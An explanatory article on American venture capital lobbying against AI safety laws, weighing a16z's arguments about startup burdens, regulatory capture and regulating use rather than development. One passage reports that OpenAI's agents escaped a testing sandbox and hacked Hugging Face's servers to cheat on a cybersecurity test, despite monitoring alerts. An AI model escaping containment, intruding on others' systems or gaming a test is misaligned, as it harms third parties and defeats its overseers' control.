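# Venture capital lobbying and the public arguments against AI safety regulation

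## The firms, the laws and what is in dispute

Since 2023, several American venture capital firms have campaigned against AI safety regulation, meaning laws that require developers of advanced AI to assess, disclose or reduce the risk of severe harm. The most prominent is Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Y Combinator has often campaigned alongside it. They argue that these laws burden small companies more than large ones, that the law should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate its development, and that conflicting state rules would help China catch up. Supporters of the laws reply that the firms have misdescribed the bills and stand to lose money from the laws. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so most of the fight has been over bills in California and New York.

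### How a law on AI developers reaches an investor

A venture capital firm invests pooled money in young companies. The money comes mostly from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, who commit it to a fund for about ten years. The firm uses it to buy stakes in startups, which become its portfolio companies, and sells the stakes when a larger company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange. A firm commonly charges the fund about 2 per cent a year and keeps about 20 per cent of the profit.

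In 2012, for example, a16z put $100 million into GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. When Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, a16z's stake brought in more than $1 billion. Under the common terms, the firm would keep about $180 million of a $900 million gain, and its investors would get the rest. But most investments return little or nothing, and one or two very large successes pay for the whole fund.

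Venture investors care about laws that exempt small companies partly because a fund's return depends on the one or two startups that may grow large enough to lose the exemption. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It has almost no effect on the startups a firm is funding this year, but it could later apply to the most successful of them.

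Regulation can also affect investors indirectly, because many of their portfolio companies build products on other companies' models instead of training large models themselves. Some of these are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. If a law led a developer to withhold a model, the companies that build on it would lose a supplier. In a letter to California state senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned that startups could suddenly lose access to a model if the state ordered its developer to shut it down.

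The size of the exposure depends on the law. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the California and New York statutes by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to its main duties. Some rules could even raise a portfolio's value, by binding only a startup's largest competitors or by making customers more willing to trust AI products. An investor who opposes a law as light as SB 53 probably has more to fear from what later laws might add to it.

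### The firms

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in 2009. In its August 2024 letter, the firm reported over $35 billion in committed capital and stakes in nearly 100 AI development firms. By March 2026 it managed at least $90 billion, which includes the current value of its holdings as well as money its investors have promised. It has backed Mistral AI, a French developer of open-weight models, and in 2025 led the $2 billion first funding round of Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI staff.

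a16z presents itself as the defender of "Little Tech", its name for startups and small technology companies, but its financial interests also include large companies. It owned about a tenth of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, when SpaceX bought Cursor in June 2026 for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. SpaceX trains frontier models, the most capable models of their time, so a16z received its gain on a startup as stock in a large AI developer.

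The firm's policy staff write to legislators, publish proposals and meet officials. The letter to Wiener, a fair sample of this work, sets out seven objections to a single bill, from the cost threshold to the treatment of open-weight models. It also argues that the bill would unconstitutionally burden commerce between states. According to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*, the firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates).

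Y Combinator takes in groups of very young startups several times a year and gives each one $500,000 and about three months of advice in return for a small stake. Its policy staff recruit support from among the thousands of founders it has funded. In June 2024 it organised a letter against SB 1047, Wiener's first AI safety bill, and more than a hundred startups signed it. In April 2025 it joined a16z in launching the American Innovators Network, a coalition that lobbies on behalf of small AI companies.

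General Catalyst, a venture firm founded in 2000, has kept a lower profile in the fights over state bills. Its chief executive, Hemant Taneja, promoted voluntary commitments on responsible AI for startups and their investors in 2023, and the firm set up the General Catalyst Institute as its policy arm in 2024. It holds stakes in Mistral and in Anthropic, a frontier developer that endorsed SB 53, which shows that a venture firm can invest in companies with opposing positions on legislation.

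### The bills in California and New York

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies. The bill set that threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, says developers would have had to test such models for the ability to cause critical harm and put safeguards in place. These harms included attacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. Developers would also have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down completely. The state's Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost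 of the training computation for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones.

Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored the bill, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The venture firms and several large developers opposed it, and the two sides disagreed even about whom it covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored where people used them.

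Newsom then convened a working group of experts to design a framework for frontier models, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The other main parts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, are a transparency report, a system for reporting critical safety incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 requires no outside audit or shutdown switch. It lets developers choose their own precautions, whereas SB 1047 would have required precautions of a kind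 the state prescribed.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to changes, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes brought it close to SB 53. The amended text of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, Morrison Foerster reports. A first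 violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, where the original text allowed $10 million, and the limit for each later violation is $3 million instead of $30 million. The original maximums match the penalties that the developer of a $100 million model would have faced under SB 1047.

New York still requires more than California in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Large developers must register with a new state office and share its running costs. The registration requirement affects investors directly, because a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it.

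The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration has already opened, and on 17 November 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, endorses mandatory transparency as the right place to start.

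In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order supports federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws. a16z also favours preemption.

California is moving back towards SB 1047. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after AI systems had caused a series of security incidents, Newsom told state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, published in November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include safety standards set by the state, mandatory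 independent testing, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) covers a bill to slow AI development, put forward by the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and a state senator. Neither the recommendations nor the bill is law yet.

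Bonta has also sued OpenAI over a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The two main claims rest on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The case will therefore test how much existing law can do about an AI accident. In its letter, a16z was confident in existing law, and called SB 1047 unnecessary partly because the gravest harms were already illegal.

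### Who the critics are

The people who oppose these laws have very different financial stakes in them. Investors and their staff have the most direct stake, because their income depends on what their portfolio companies are worth. They include Andreessen; Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z who argued publicly against SB 1047; and Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator.

Other critics are researchers with commercial ties to investors. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for the image collection ImageNet, published an article against SB 1047 in August 2024. Earlier that year she had co-founded World Labs, a startup with a16z among its investors. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, also opposed the bill. He runs AI Fund, which builds and finances startups with outside investors' money, so he could equally be counted as an investor. Such ties do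 not determine a person's view of every law. Li later co-led the working group that Newsom convened after the veto, and SB 53 drew on its report.

Some critics have no publicly known ties of this kind. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who did doctoral research there, argue that a model's safety depends heavily on who uses it and for what, so rules aimed at the model itself will miss much of the danger. Neither is known to work for a venture firm or hold a stake in a company that one has funded, though this isn't proof, since academics seldom publish their holdings. They do not oppose regulation in general and have long pressed AI developers to disclose more.

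A speaker's ties to industry can also change, so the date of a statement matters. Yann LeCun attacked SB 1047 in 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which the bill would probably have covered. He left in late 2025 to found a startup. Working for Meta gave him a reason to oppose the bill, but he was not yet a founder who needed investors.

### Four separate questions

Arguments about these critics tend to conflate four questions that each need separate evidence: whether a factual claim is true, whether the argument built on it is sound, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it spread because people paid to promote it.

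In its 2024 letter, Andreessen Horowitz reported that the computation used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year, and concluded that SB 1047's thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups. The growth rate is a measurement from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how developers train their models. The firm's conclusion doesn't follow from that rate alone, because if the largest developers account for most of the growth, the rate is a poor guide to how many startups will cross the thresholds.

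Whether a16z's staff believed the conclusion is a separate question. People can draw bad inferences in good faith, so evidence of insincerity would come from what the same people say to other audiences and do with their own money. Lobbying and campaign records can show who paid to circulate the argument and how far it spread, but not whether it is sound.

Opponents of the firms often conclude that an argument is false because investors paid for it, while the firms' defenders often conclude that it has merit because the person making it plainly believes it. Both inferences skip the step of assessing the argument itself. Where Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument as a16z, a reader can judge their version without considering the firm's motives.

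## The argument that safety rules favour large companies over startups

At the centre of a16z's campaign is an argument about competition. Rules meant to make AI safer, it goes, will in practice protect the largest AI companies from smaller ones. Set out in full, it has four steps:

1. Complying with a regulation has fixed costs, such as legal advice, audits and record-keeping, which a company must pay whatever its size.
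2. Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's spending than of a large one's.
3. Large companies therefore gain on their smaller rivals when the state regulates an industry, and they lobby for it to do so.
4. AI safety rules will therefore reduce competition and leave a few large companies in control.

In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), a manifesto promising to fight for startups, a16z founders Andreessen and Horowitz write that successful companies try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking laws that newcomers cannot cope with. Andreessen had already applied this idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), where he warned of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from competition by startups and open-source software. A month later, he said on a podcast that big companies wanted a market in which nobody could build AI without "fleets of lawyers",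 as Confino reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (2023). An a16z spokesperson declined to say which companies he meant.

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, said on the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025) that compliance costs "won't be borne equally by every player", because a small company has to take a larger share of its engineers and salespeople off their real work. He said on a16z's podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* in September 2025 that many of the startups he works with have no general counsel.

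The manifesto's support for competition is inconsistent, because it also includes a complaint that regulators stop large companies from buying startups. Such sales bring venture firms money, but each one can also remove a competitor.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety law costs every company it covers $1 million a year, enough for perhaps three specialists and an outside review. A 20-person startup that spends $250,000 a year per employee has an annual budget of $5 million. Suppose a frontier developer spends $10 billion a year, and a third company has just passed $500 million in annual revenue and spends all of it. The table shows what share of each company's spending the law would take, first if it covers every company and then if it exempts those with revenue below $500 million.

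| Company | Annual spending | Cost with no exemption | Cost with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-person startup | $5 million | 20% | 0% |
| Company just over the threshold | $500 million | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Frontier developer | $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the startup's compliance costs are 2,000 times the frontier developer's relative to spending, and a16z's complaint is plainly right. The exemption removes the startup's costs entirely, so its burden becomes smaller than the developer's. The company in the middle row still bears 20 times the developer's burden, but 0.2 per cent of spending is unlikely to decide whether it survives. If compliance cost $10 million instead, the figure would be 2 per cent, which might lead a growing company to consider staying below the exemption threshold.

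Real compliance costs are only partly fixed. According to Silicon Continent's *Is GDPR Undermining Innovation*, surveys of companies under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), put the cost at between $1.3 million for small companies and $70 million for larger ones. Larger companies may thus pay about fifty times as much. But a large technology company can be thousands of times the size of a small one, so the cost relative to company size still falls as companies grow. The claim about fixed costs therefore holds, but less strongly than assumed in the table.

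### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

The inference from unequal costs to lobbying relies on the theory of regulatory capture, in which regulation favours an industry's interests over the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known statement in 1971, when he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". Until then, economists had commonly explained regulation as a government's attempt to correct market failures. Dickinson quotes Stigler's line in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article against writing special laws for new technologies. In Stigler's account, politicians supply regulation and industries give them votes and money in return. Often an industry most wants to control who may enter it. Occupational licensing is a standard example, since people already in a trade often help set the conditions for joining it.

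The theory also holds that the public doesn't stop this because each person loses too little to act. Suppose a law gives ten companies $10 million each and costs 100 million consumers one dollar each. Every company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, but hardly any consumer has reason to write a letter. Dickinson expects the same imbalance to let companies such as Google and Facebook shape the rules on AI.

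A law like SB 53 reverses this imbalance, because its main costs fall on a few very large companies while its benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, is spread across everyone. By the logic of capture, those companies have the strongest reason to organise and would use their influence to weaken the law. Large developers might still gain from a weak law, for instance if it headed off a stricter one. But that is a different complaint from a16z's, and the remedy for it would be a stronger law.

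Andreessen's version of the theory comes from Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission. In 1983 Yandle pointed out that two groups favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them, while bootleggers quietly profited from a day without legal competition.

Andreessen moves the story to national Prohibition in the 1920s. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from barriers to entry. He also counts anyone paid a salary or grant to warn about AI as a bootlegger. This stretches the model a good deal, since Yandle's bootlegger makes money because the law shuts out competitors, while a university researcher's pay doesn't depend on whether startups can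 enter the AI market.

The bootleggers-and-Baptists model can explain why a coalition forms and why a law has particular provisions. It can't show that the law is bad, and Andreessen grants that the Baptists may be right. The model also fits the coalition against SB 1047, which brought together investors who had money at stake and academics who objected on principle.

Andreessen's main precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He argues that the big banks took it over, and that the banks considered too big to fail at the time are much larger now. They are larger, but American banks had been merging since the 1980s, so the Act may not be the cause. The largest banks also lobbied hard against many of the Act's provisions.

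### What the large developers did

Several large AI companies asked for regulation in 2023, so it was reasonable to believe they wanted it. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and Microsoft also proposed licensing. Licensing is the kind of rule that Stigler's theory fits best, because whoever influences the agency can influence who gets to compete. In July, seven companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments with the White House. Perault cites this on the a16z podcast as a case of large companies settling terms that future startups had no part in. Two of the seven, Anthropic and Inflection AI, were themselves startups less than three years old, though very well funded.

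The companies behaved differently once legislators wrote binding bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, without formally endorsing the bill. The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which led some critics to accuse it of seeking regulatory capture. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state law if they had already signed up to federal or European commitments. Trade groups representing Google and Meta opposed SB 53, although Meta and OpenAI spoke well of it after Newsom signed it.

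Something similar happened in Europe. In 2022 OpenAI urged EU officials not to classify its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the Act's voluntary code of practice for such models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed.

This record fits poorly with the claim that large companies lobby for regulation because it protects them. A defender of the claim could answer that these companies wanted licensing, or a single mild federal law, and opposed state bills that would have bound them without binding anyone else. That may well be true, but then investors have used the argument against SB 1047 and SB 53, which were not the laws the large companies wanted. Perault himself says on the a16z podcast that few people now call for licensing.

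a16z and the large companies have also sometimes taken the same side. In November 2024 the firm's founders published a joint statement with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) stresses what "innovators big and small" can do together. Andreessen was also on Meta's board in 2024, when Meta and a16z both opposed SB 1047. The two had a legitimate shared interest, since many startups build on the open-weight models that Meta released.

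### Evidence from European privacy law

The best evidence that a technology law can hurt startups comes from the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018 and governs how organisations of almost any size handle the personal data of people in the EU. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in Europe and the United States before and after that date. Any fall in European deals relative to American ones is an estimate of the law's effect, provided nothing else caused the change.

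Jia, Jin and Wagman published their first results in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), only six months after the GDPR took effect. Within weeks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, cited the results in *Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (2018). ITIF reported 18 per cent fewer deals and a fall of more than half in the money invested, and concluded that the study had validated predictions of harm.

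The final paper used data from January 2014 to April 2019. European companies closed 26.1 per cent fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The average sum raised per deal fell by 33.8 per cent, according to the Data Catalyst Institute's *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*. The 2018 paper acknowledges support for Wagman from Data Catalyst. The decline was sharpest among companies that were newer, worked with data or sold to consumers, according to the abstract of *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*. The result for newer companies is what the fixed-cost argument predicts, and Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) offer the same explanation in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*.

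The size of the estimate is uncertain. If an investor backs a startup in Boston instead of one in Berlin, Europe loses a deal and America gains one, so the gap between them grows by two. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, the economists acknowledge that money may have moved in this way, and that some investors may simply have been waiting to see how the law worked. Their comparison of Europe with the rest of the world outside America gave similar results, which supports the estimate. But they had less than a year of data after the law took effect, and the decline was larger in the first six months than in the next six. Investments in European privacy and security companies, by contrast, rose by 50 per cent, according to AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*.

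A later study by some of the same economists, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't. This stricter design removes the effect of anything that hit all European startups alike, such as a recession or a change in tax law. In the data-dependent industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 per cent relative to the rest. This measure is narrower than all venture deals, so it doesn't replace the earlier figure, but it makes a general European slump a less plausible explanation. An earlier version of the study estimated a loss of about $1.6 billion a year in American investment, which shrank over time, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*.

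*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, came closer to measuring competition than a count of startup deals does. It tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, above all Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

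The main challenge to this research is Bradford's *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), which argues that Europe trails America in technology for deeper reasons than regulation. One is that differences in law, politics and culture between member states make it hard for a European company to grow across the continent, as The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* explains. Others include weaker capital markets and harsher bankruptcy laws. Europe's venture investment over the past decade has averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP, against 0.7 per cent in America, and the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, can't account for a gap that already existed. But Bradford and the GDPR studies can both be right, because Bradford is explaining the gap and the studies measure a change after one law.

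Bradford also argues that regulation can encourage innovation, and gives the example of Apple, which responded to the GDPR by letting users stop apps from tracking them. Apple kept its own access to the data and gained an edge in advertising. This is a reasonable example of innovation, but the company that benefited was one of the largest in the world, which is consistent with a16z's argument that regulation favours large companies.

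Overall European venture activity generally rose through 2021, according to CCIA's *Analysis of the Performance of European Venture Capital Funded Startups* (2026). This is consistent with the studies, since European investment can grow and still fall behind American investment. CCIA, a trade association whose members include several of the largest technology companies, used the figures to argue that Europe had never needed rules to protect startups from dominant platforms. Here too, the large companies' representatives were opposing regulation.

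The GDPR's lessons for an AI safety law depend on which companies the AI law covers. The GDPR applies to nearly every business that handles personal data, so it resembles the "no exemption" column of the table. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules can apply to companies of any size, though the Act gives small ones some relief. They were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay after industry and policymakers raised concerns about competitiveness, according to Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026). Large manufacturers such as Airbus had asked for a pause, as had Mistral, the French startup in a16z's portfolio.

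SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and its main duties cover so few companies that nobody could repeat the GDPR studies on it. Evidence will have to come from the companies' own accounts of what they spent. Perault told the Technology Policy Institute he regretted that governments rarely build such measurement into a law, and he doubted that anyone would properly understand the AI Act's effect on European developers even two years in. His firm could help by asking its portfolio companies how many hours and dollars they spend on each new law.

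### Whether exemptions answer the argument

Supporters of SB 53 and the RAISE Act respond that the laws exempt small companies from their main duties. Perault replied on the a16z podcast that he takes no comfort from hearing that a rule covers only three or five companies. The firm wants many companies to compete at the frontier, and a rule designed for five may suit a market where only that many compete.

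Perault himself lists data, computing power and the cost of talent as barriers to that market, and these are much higher. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40 per cent of its peak speed. It would take about 70 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in both laws. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, a single training run would cost $140 million, so a startup that can afford one can also afford $1 million for compliance.

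The stronger reply is that a fixed compute threshold will cover more companies as computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same training run will cost about $18 million in six years, and many more startups will be able to afford it. A law with only a compute threshold would then apply to companies that legislators never meant to regulate. The EU AI Act is vulnerable to this because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and sets no minimum revenue.

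The revenue test in SB 53 and the RAISE Act goes out of date much more slowly. With inflation at 3 per cent a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $370 million in today's money. California's Department of Technology must also review the definitions in SB 53 every year and recommend changes, though the legislature does not have to adopt them. Legislators sometimes raise thresholds that have come to cover too many companies. In 2018, for example, Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion.

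Some startups will cross the thresholds while they are still young. Thinking Machines Lab's $2 billion first round would pay for several training runs above the compute threshold. SB 53 doesn't count money raised from investors as revenue, so a startup that trained such a model but earned less than $500 million would have to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but would not need the full safety plan. Revenue can also grow quickly. Cursor, which makes coding tools, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in late 2025, roughly three years after its founding. A company like that would face the main duties if it also trained a frontier model, and would spend 0.1 or 0.2 per cent of its budget on them under the table's assumptions.

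The exemption will matter more if the duties grow. California's November recommendations include mandatory independent testing, which would probably cost a good deal more than publishing a plan. If a legislature required such testing of every developer, the 20-person startup would be back in the position a16z describes.

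## The argument that law should govern the use of AI, not its development

The California and New York laws apply to a company because it has built a powerful model, whether or not anyone has misused it. a16z thinks this is the wrong basis for regulation. Perault (2025) argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law has traditionally judged a technology by "how it's used, not how it's made". He pointed out that no statute specifies how companies must build computers, but anyone who uses one to commit a crime is liable. He made the same point about hammers and about the protocols behind websites and email, whose developers had no regulatory duties.

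On the ITIF podcast *The Case for Smarter AI Regulation, With Matt Perault*, Perault added that rules on development work like a tax, because they slow beneficial models along with harmful ones. He guessed that at least 80 per cent of AI proposals were of this kind, though he hadn't counted.

The argument has four premises:

1. AI does harm when somebody uses it, not when a company builds it.
2. Existing criminal, consumer-protection and civil-rights law already covers harmful uses.
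3. Developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model.
4. Risks from development itself are too speculative to legislate on.

Perault wants prosecutors to have more money and technical training. He would also accept new laws where there is evidence of a gap in existing law, provided they target harmful conduct.

### Three test cases

The premises hold for only some harms. The table shows whether they hold for a fraudster who writes scam emails with a chatbot, an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and modifies it, and a model that breaks into another company's systems while its developer is still testing it.

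| Premise | Fraudster with a chatbot | Modified open-weight model | Accident in internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm arises in use | Yes | Yes, but release makes it possible | Only if testing counts as use |
| Existing law covers it | Yes | Covers the attacker, probably not the developer | Unclear |
| The developer can't foresee it | True of each fraud | True of each attack, not of the type | No, there were warnings |
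| The risk is speculative | No, fraud is common | Partly | No, it has happened |

Fraud suits a16z's argument best. It is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. According to a Just Security analysis of generative AI, most criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, and a fraudster knows what he is doing. The developer usually can't tell whether a model is being used for fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for a scam. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things, which is almost exactly Perault's analogy. Email filters and banks have more of the context, so they have a better chance of stopping the fraud.

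A modified model is a harder case for laws that govern only use. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and then publishes its weights. A criminal group retrains the model until it stops refusing, then uses it to break into a hospital's network. Hacking laws cover the group, but the police would have to find it to enforce them. The developer is probably safe from prosecution, because aiding a crime generally requires intent. In a civil suit, the developer would blame the group.

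The developer couldn't have predicted that attack, but it could have predicted that someone would remove the refusals, because people routinely do this to open-weight models. It could also have measured how well the model could hack without them. Wiener (2024) explained in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, addressed to Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, that the bill's testing duty also concerned what a model was able to do. A law can require tests for a short list of dangerous abilities without expecting anyone to foresee every use.

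The testing accident is the Hugging Face breach, over which California is suing OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A model that OpenAI had never released did most of the work, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

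a16z could answer that OpenAI was using the model when it tested it, so this too was a harmful use. But if testing counts as use, then a law on how companies test their own models is a law on use, and Perault's principle no longer rules out the bills he opposes.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed that models were reaching the open internet from the sandbox. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised a second alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue.

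### Whether existing law covers an AI accident

A human who knowingly did what the agents did would plainly have committed a crime, but the question is more complex for an autonomous agent, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarises a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, as finding that an agent can't itself violate hacking law but the person behind it might. Prosecuting the company is no easier, because corporate criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. Tucker (2026) reported in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some legal experts therefore expect any criminal case to face an extremely high burden.

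Civil law looks more promising. Besides the state's own case, the public-interest law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the group alleges OpenAI's staff caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The warnings in May and June may help the group show this. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

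LASST also relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. It bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously (as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). a16z can fairly count this as support, since the law fills a gap in liability without setting rules for how to build a model. But it is also a new law about AI, which suggests that the older law was not enough. It only removes a defence, so LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

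Lawsuits also depend on someone being willing to sue, and Hugging Face chose not to. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power and complete records of the agents' actions, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). LASST, which wasn't attacked, has to argue that responding to the breach diverted its work and resources.

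The new AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois did little better, because they require developers to report only "critical safety incidents", such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI was therefore probably under no legal duty to disclose the breach, according to MIT Technology Review reporting summarised by newsroomamerica.com in *Media Monitor* (2026). The breach shows a gap in laws on use, but it doesn't show that the current laws on development fill it.

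### Drugs, aircraft and pathogens

Perault's history leaves out several industries in which the law governs development. An American drug company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration before it tests a new drug on people, and needs the agency's approval before it sells it. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, and even a prototype needs a special certificate to fly.

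Research on dangerous pathogens is a closer match for the testing accident, because a leak can do harm before anyone has a product to sell. Nathan Labenz put this comparison to Perault in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of his AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Perault said he didn't know the law on biological research, but assumed that it gave researchers broad latitude and punished anyone who released a virus. American law goes further, requiring any laboratory that wants to keep Ebola virus or anthrax bacteria to register with the federal government, accept inspections and put its staff through security checks. Possessing them without registering is a crime even if nothing escapes.

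Labenz's main objection was that some harms can't be undone. If a laboratory leak had killed ten million people, a fine would do little. Perault replied that society had not responded to Covid by making all biological research harder, because the same research helps to prevent pandemics. That is a good argument against broad restrictions, but a weaker one against rules for the few laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms. SB 53 similarly places its main duties on a few companies.

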